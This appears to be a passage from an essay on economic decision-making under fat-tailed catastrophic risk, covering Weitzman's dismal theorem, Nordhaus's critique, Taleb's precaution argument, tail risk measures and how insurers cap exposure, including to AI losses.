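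The method also fails if the expected loss is finite but nobody can estimate it. Suppose floods have a 1% chance each year of causing more than $1 billion in damage, as in the earlier example, and a barrier that prevents all damage from such floods costs $50 million a year. The formula for the tail expectation implies that the barrier is worth its cost only if α is 1.25 or below. If there are 25 large floods on record and the estimate of α is exactly 1.25, the 95% interval runs from about 0.76 to 1.74. The expected damage prevented each year is $24 million at the upper end and infinite at the lower end, so we can't tell from the data whether the barrier is worth its cost.

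Cost-benefit arguments about AI policy reach opposite conclusions. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis, who finds "an overwhelming case against the current regulation of AI for existential risks". He argues that regulation would obstruct progress with extraordinary benefits. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) compares expected costs and benefits and concludes that a planner acting for all of humanity would pay a great deal to reduce even a low risk of extinction.

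### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman expressed the problem mathematically for climate change. He asks how much people today should give up to guarantee one extra unit of consumption about two centuries from now.

He starts with a standard utility function, which converts consumption C into well-being:

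U(C) = C^(1-η)/(1-η),

where η measures aversion to risk. Under this function, an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(-η). With η = 2, the value Weitzman considers plausible, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to someone left with 1% of it.

Set today's consumption at 1 and write future consumption as C = e^Y, so that Y is negative if people become poorer. An extra unit is then worth e^(-ηY). If Y has a normal distribution with mean μ and a known standard deviation s, the expected value of an extra unit is

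exp(-ημ + η²s²/2),

apart from a discount for the delay. This is finite, and economists use the formula routinely.

But nobody knows s. A forecaster who estimates it from a limited number of observations gets a Student t distribution for Y, as the section on technological outcomes explained, and the density of that distribution falls only as a power of |y|. For large falls in consumption, the expected value therefore adds up terms proportional to

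|y|^(-m) · e^(η|y|),

where m increases with the amount of data and prior knowledge. The exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the sum is infinite for every finite m. Discounting the future doesn't help, because a fraction of an infinite amount is still infinite. Weitzman shows that the same thing happens with many other distributions whose scale is unknown.

The power law here applies to the logarithm of consumption, so consumption has a tail fatter than any power law. This is why the result holds however much data the forecaster has.

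With more data, the problem arises only at more extreme outcomes. With m = 20 and η = 2, the terms shrink until |y| reaches 10 and then grow. At that point consumption is e^(-10), or about 1/22,000, of today's level, which is about 45 cents a year for someone who now consumes $10,000, so the infinity comes from outcomes in which everyone would already have starved.

Weitzman therefore adds a floor D on consumption, below which people die. He derives it from the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, divided by that reduction. If this value is λ times a year's consumption and η = 2, then D = 1/(1 + λ). Studies of individuals suggest a λ of roughly 100, which puts the floor at about 1% of today's consumption. λ should be much higher for the survival of civilisation, but nobody knows how much. Under Weitzman's "dismal theorem",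 the expected value of an extra unit of consumption grows without limit as λ does.

A simpler example shows how much the floor can matter. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe. If it happens, consumption falls below a fraction c of today's level with probability c^α, and any outcome below the floor is treated as equal to the floor. Without a catastrophe, consumption stays the same, so an extra unit of consumption is worth 1. The table shows how much the possible catastrophe adds to the expected value of an extra unit when η = 2.

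| Floor, as a share of today's consumption | α = 3 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0.02 | 2 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.02 | 20 |
| 1/10,000 | 0.02 | 200 |

An economist can ignore the floor when α = 3, but when α = 1, each tenfold reduction in the floor raises the answer tenfold, and no data show where the floor is.

### Nordhaus's objections

William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, accepted that the choice of distribution matters but argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He developed the argument in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010).

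Nordhaus's simplest objection is to the utility function, which treats zero consumption as infinitely bad. Suppose an asteroid might destroy all consumption and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. Under this function, society should pay whether the probability is one in ten billion or one in 10^1,000,000. Societies actually accept tiny risks of extinction when prevention is ruinously expensive, so he suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely so.

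Nordhaus also questions whether the probability distribution for warming has a fat tail. Weitzman's model treats scientists as if they learned about the climate only by drawing samples, but most of what they know about its response to carbon dioxide comes from physics. Nordhaus uses 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data to estimate that doubling the concentration of carbon dioxide can't warm the planet by more than about 12°C. If warming has a firm upper limit, the expected loss in Weitzman's model is finite.

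Nordhaus's most useful objection for decision-makers is that the theorem leaves out policy. The benefit of a policy is how much it reduces the expected loss. If no available policy could stop the very largest asteroids, the damage they would do is the same with or without a policy, so it does not affect the choice. The best policy can therefore depend only on moderate events even when a risk has an infinite expected loss.

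Finally, Nordhaus looked for fat tails in economic history. He collected data on output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 and measured declines over ten-year periods. Output fell by at least 15% in 11% of the periods and by more than half in 1.1%. The tail exponent for the declines was about 4.2. He says that with an exponent of 3, the expected value of an extra unit would be infinite only if η were at least 4, which is higher than people's observed aversion to risk.

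That threshold should be 3, because if consumption falls below a fraction c with probability proportional to c^α, the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is infinite when η is at or above α. The threshold of 4 is correct for expected utility itself. His evidence is also weakest for the worst cases. For declines of more than 70%, he estimates an exponent of 2.36 with a standard error of 0.75, which doesn't rule out values below 2. He acknowledges that this standard error is too small because the periods overlap, and that the most extreme observations all come from Liberia. Single countries can also trade with the rest of the world and receive aid, so their declines are weak evidence about a worldwide collapse.

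### Weitzman's answer

In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman replied to the first of these papers. He agreed that changing the utility function or cutting off the tail can remove the infinity. The result is then a large finite number that depends on how the infinity was removed, so the analysis still gives no reliable answer. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), he calls infinity "a side show".

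In the later article, Weitzman compares two distributions for the warming that eventually follows a doubling of greenhouse gases. Both have a median of 3°C and a 15% chance of exceeding 4.5°C, but one is normal and the other is a power law with α close to 3. The chance of exceeding 10°C is 1.4% under the power law and less than one in a million under the normal distribution.

He then assumes, for the sake of argument, that warming of 10°C would kill all of humanity. American studies estimate the value of a statistical life at about $10 million, or 200 years of average income, so removing a 5% risk of death is worth ten years of income. The table extends this calculation to two concentrations of greenhouse gases, in parts per million (ppm).

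| Concentration | Chance of 10°C, power law | Worth of removing it | Chance of 10°C, normal | Worth of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 ppm | 1.9% | 3.8 years' income | 1 in 100,000 | 18 hours' income |
| 800 ppm | 4.8% | 9.6 years' income | 0.64% | 1.3 years' income |

At 600 ppm, prevention is worth either several years' income or less than a day's, depending on the shape of the tail. Weitzman says his example has many serious flaws, but it shows that the problem remains even when every quantity is finite and the variance exists.

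The assumed damage matters as much as the assumed warming. In Nordhaus's model, damage rises roughly with the square of the warming, so 10°C of warming reduces output by only 19%. Over two centuries, that loss is equivalent to the economy growing by 1.9% a year instead of 2%. Weitzman points out that Nordhaus never intended this formula for such high temperatures, and that using it for them makes extreme warming look negligible whatever its probability. An upper limit on warming doesn't settle the dispute, because the damage at that limit is unknown.

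Nordhaus also argued that people could wait, learn more and correct their course later. Weitzman answered that a warning might come too late, because about 35% of any carbon dioxide added to the atmosphere is still there after 100 years and 20% after 1,000. With other technologies too, waiting for evidence is safer when people can quickly undo what they have done.

Nordhaus worried that the theorem would leave people anxious about countless improbable disasters. Weitzman replied that there are only about half a dozen other serious candidates, including pandemics, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems", and that each may deserve its own rough estimate. If a policymaker gives equal weight to a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed model, he argues, policy should lean towards the fat-tailed one, just as a homeowner with conflicting advice about fire insurance shouldn't decide by tossing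 a coin. His argument supports stricter limits on emissions than the usual models recommend, but he concedes that it doesn't determine how strict they should be.

### The case for precaution

Taleb draws a stronger conclusion from fat tails. In March 2020 the epidemiologist John Ioannidis warned that governments were responding to COVID-19 without reliable data. Taleb replied in a post on the pandemic that unreliable data are a reason to be more careful, just as a passenger who doubts the pilot's skill gets off the plane. When a threat can spread through a system and endanger its survival, he demands "evidence of no harm" before anyone takes the risk, and he wants action while the threat is still small and easy to stop.

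One reason to treat survival differently is that ruin ends the series of draws. A gambler who keeps making bets with a positive expected return will almost surely go bankrupt eventually if each bet carries a 1% chance of losing everything. A society that faces an independent 1% risk of ruin each year has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of surviving a century, and gains in the good years can't make up for ruin.

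When harm spreads, uncertainty about its growth rate also increases the expected harm. Suppose an outbreak starts with one case and grows by 10% a day. After 60 days there are about 300 cases. If the growth rate is instead equally likely to be 5% or 15%, there are about 19 or 4,400 cases, and the expected number is 2,200. The average growth rate is still 10%, but the expected outbreak is seven times as large. Early action is most valuable if the rate is 15%, because stopping the outbreak on day 50 instead of day 60 then leaves only a quarter as many cases.

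Greater uncertainty can also weaken the case for precaution. Suppose the annual risk of ruin is equally likely to be zero or 2%, instead of a known 1%. The chance of surviving a century rises from 37% to 57%, because in half the cases there is no danger. Uncertainty raises the expected harm only when harm grows faster and faster with the unknown quantity, as the size of an outbreak does with its growth rate.

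The passenger's decision is also easy because the passenger loses little by taking another flight. The rule cannot be used to decide if the precaution itself could cause a catastrophe, or if giving up a technology leaves people exposed to another threat that the technology would have prevented.

### Serious warnings and frivolous ones

Tetlock and colleagues object that if precaution doesn't require probabilities, anyone with a sufficiently frightening story could block any technology. Their examples are genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva.

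They describe the choice using signal detection theory, which separates a forecaster's skill from their willingness to raise the alarm. A forecaster who warns more readily catches more real threats but also raises more false alarms. A more skilled forecaster raises fewer false alarms while catching the same share of threats. The table illustrates this with their hypothetical curves, which are roughly based on results from the IARPA tournament. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that trigger a warning.

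| Share of real threats caught | False-alarm rate, superforecasters | False-alarm rate, ordinary forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

(The formula behind the curves gives 69%, not 67%.) They think forecasters should try to improve the curve and policymakers should choose a point on it. Taleb's programme amounts to choosing a point near the bottom of the table, where superforecasters have only a small advantage.

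When real threats are rare, most warnings are false, even those from superforecasters. Suppose 10 of 1,000 alarming stories are true. To catch 84% of the real threats, superforecasters raise about 495 false alarms and ordinary forecasters about 660, or 59 and 79 for each real threat caught. Acting on every superforecaster warning is then worthwhile only if preventing one real disaster is worth about 60 times the cost of one precaution. The curves describe skill on the tournament's questions, which left out rare events.

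Taleb and his co-authors had already restricted their argument to "a precise class of fat-tailed multiplicative processes" with systemic risk. This class includes epidemics, because infected people infect others, but excludes many other frightening scenarios, such as a bridge collapse, which doesn't cause other bridges to collapse. An AI failure would qualify if it could spread from agent to agent, as messages did in the Hugging Face attack.

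Taleb and colleagues also reject the term "false positive" in insurance, where decisions depend on the whole distribution of losses, though they consider it useful in medicine. Their objection is fair for precautions against a known exposure. If a homeowner buys fire insurance and the house doesn't burn down, the purchase wasn't a response to a false alarm, because the risk was real.

But neither reply fully answers the objection. One warning about the Large Hadron Collider was that its collisions would create strange matter that converts all ordinary matter it touches. That process would be multiplicative and systemic, so Taleb's restriction doesn't exclude it. Physicists dismissed the danger with an argument about probability, namely that cosmic rays have caused more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth or the Moon. Asking whether harm can spread removes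 many frivolous warnings, but judging the rest requires some estimate of how likely the harm is, even if it is only an upper limit.

### Measures that need less information

Decision-makers who can't estimate the expected loss can set a goal and then look for the cheapest way to reach it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* distinguishes this test of cost-effectiveness from cost-benefit analysis, and notes that the Rio Declaration of 1992 uses it. The declaration bars states from citing scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against irreversible damage. The method doesn't help choose the goal, but two governments with very different estimates of a risk can still agree on the cheapest way to halve it.

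Another option is to limit exposure. A bank that lends a company at most $10 million can't lose more than that on the loan, however heavy the tail of the company's losses. Similarly, an AI agent with $1,000 in its bank account can't lose more than $1,000, provided it can't cause losses elsewhere.

Keeping failures separate limits the loss from any one cause. In the earlier example of 1,000 companies that rely on the same AI model, a defect with an annual probability of one in 200 costs them $1 billion in total. If the companies are instead divided equally among ten models with independent defects of the same probability, the expected loss from defects is still $5 million a year. The chance of at least one defect rises from 0.5% to 4.9%, but each defect now costs $100 million, and the chance that all ten models fail in the same year is negligible. The benefit depends on the defects being independent,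 which using models from different developers does not guarantee.

Engineers often plan for the largest plausible event, as the Dutch do with their dykes. Nordhaus suggests a way to check whether such a plan depends on the far tail. A city might calculate that buildings should stand at least 100 metres from a fault to be safe in the earthquake expected once in 100 years. It then repeats the calculation for the earthquake expected once in 1,000 years, once in 10,000 years and beyond. If the distance soon stops changing, the city can adopt it without knowing the far tail. If the distance keeps growing, there is no best distance, and someone has to decide where to stop. Under a power law, the once-in-1,000-years loss is 10^(1/α) times the once-in-100-years loss. That is 2.2 times as large for α = 3 and 41 times as large for α = 0.62, the estimate for pandemics.

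### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Financial firms commonly use two measures of large losses. Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a firm exceeds with a chosen probability, such as 1%. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. Suppose an investment has a 0.9% chance of losing $1 billion and otherwise loses nothing. Its VaR at the 1% level is zero, because the chance of any loss is below 1%. Its expected shortfall is $900 million. If the possible loss were $100 billion, VaR would still be zero, while expected shortfall would rise to $90 billion.

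VaR can also make diversification appear to increase risk. Two independent investments of this kind have a 1.8% chance of at least one loss, so the VaR of the pair is $1 billion, although each alone has a VaR of zero. A firm that sets limits by VaR therefore has an incentive to hold large risks that are just rare enough to be left out of VaR.

Taleb is right that expected shortfall contains information that value at risk (VaR) leaves out. But he exaggerates when he says that finance and insurance never use probabilities of exceeding a threshold to manage risk, only expected shortfalls. European rules set insurers' capital requirements by a VaR at the 0.5% level over one year.

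Expected shortfall is an average over the tail, so it can be as unstable as the mean. For a Pareto loss, it equals VaR multiplied by α/(α-1) when α is above 1, and is infinite otherwise. VaR is finite for every α, which makes it easier to estimate, but it doesn't measure how much larger a loss could be. A firm that wants to use expected shortfall for a very fat-tailed loss has to cap the loss first.

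### How insurers limit their exposure

Insurers have to price losses whose mean they can't estimate, and they do it mainly by covering only part of the loss. A policy has a limit, which is the most the insurer will pay, and usually a deductible, which is the amount the customer pays first. Reinsurers, which insure insurers, often cover only the part of a loss between two fixed amounts.

Suppose again that damage has a 1% chance of exceeding $1 billion in a year, and that a reinsurer pays for the part above $1 billion. The table shows the reinsurer's expected annual payment if it covers damage up to $10 billion, up to $100 billion, or without limit.

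| Tail exponent α | Up to $10 billion | Up to $100 billion | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| 1.1 | $21 million | $37 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $23 million | $46 million | infinite |
| 0.62 | $37 million | $125 million | infinite |

With the lower limit, a reinsurer that knows only that α lies in this range could charge $40 million plus expenses and expect to break even or better. Without a limit, no premium is high enough for the last two rows. The expected payment still varies sevenfold with the limit, but that uncertainty is small enough to include in a price.

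A limit on each policy isn't enough if many customers can suffer losses at once. An insurer that sells 1,000 policies with $10 million limits to companies using the same AI model could owe $10 billion because of one defect in that model. It also needs to limit its total payments for any one cause, or the number of its customers who depend on one model.

Insurers began to exclude or cap AI losses in 2025 and 2026. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional clauses for use from January 2026 that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began selling limited cover, designed by the start-up Armilla, for losses that companies suffer when their AI tools perform badly. Exclusions and caps don't reduce the damage, and the company responsible, its victims or the state bears any loss that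 insurers don't cover.

Governments sometimes cover part of the most extreme losses. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many reinsurers stopped covering terrorism, and in 2002 the United States Congress passed a law under which the government shares insured losses from large attacks. The law capped the combined payments of insurers and the government at $100 billion a year, leaving larger losses uncovered. A similar scheme for AI would let insurers sell cover below an agreed amount, but taxpayers would bear losses that nobody had been able to price.
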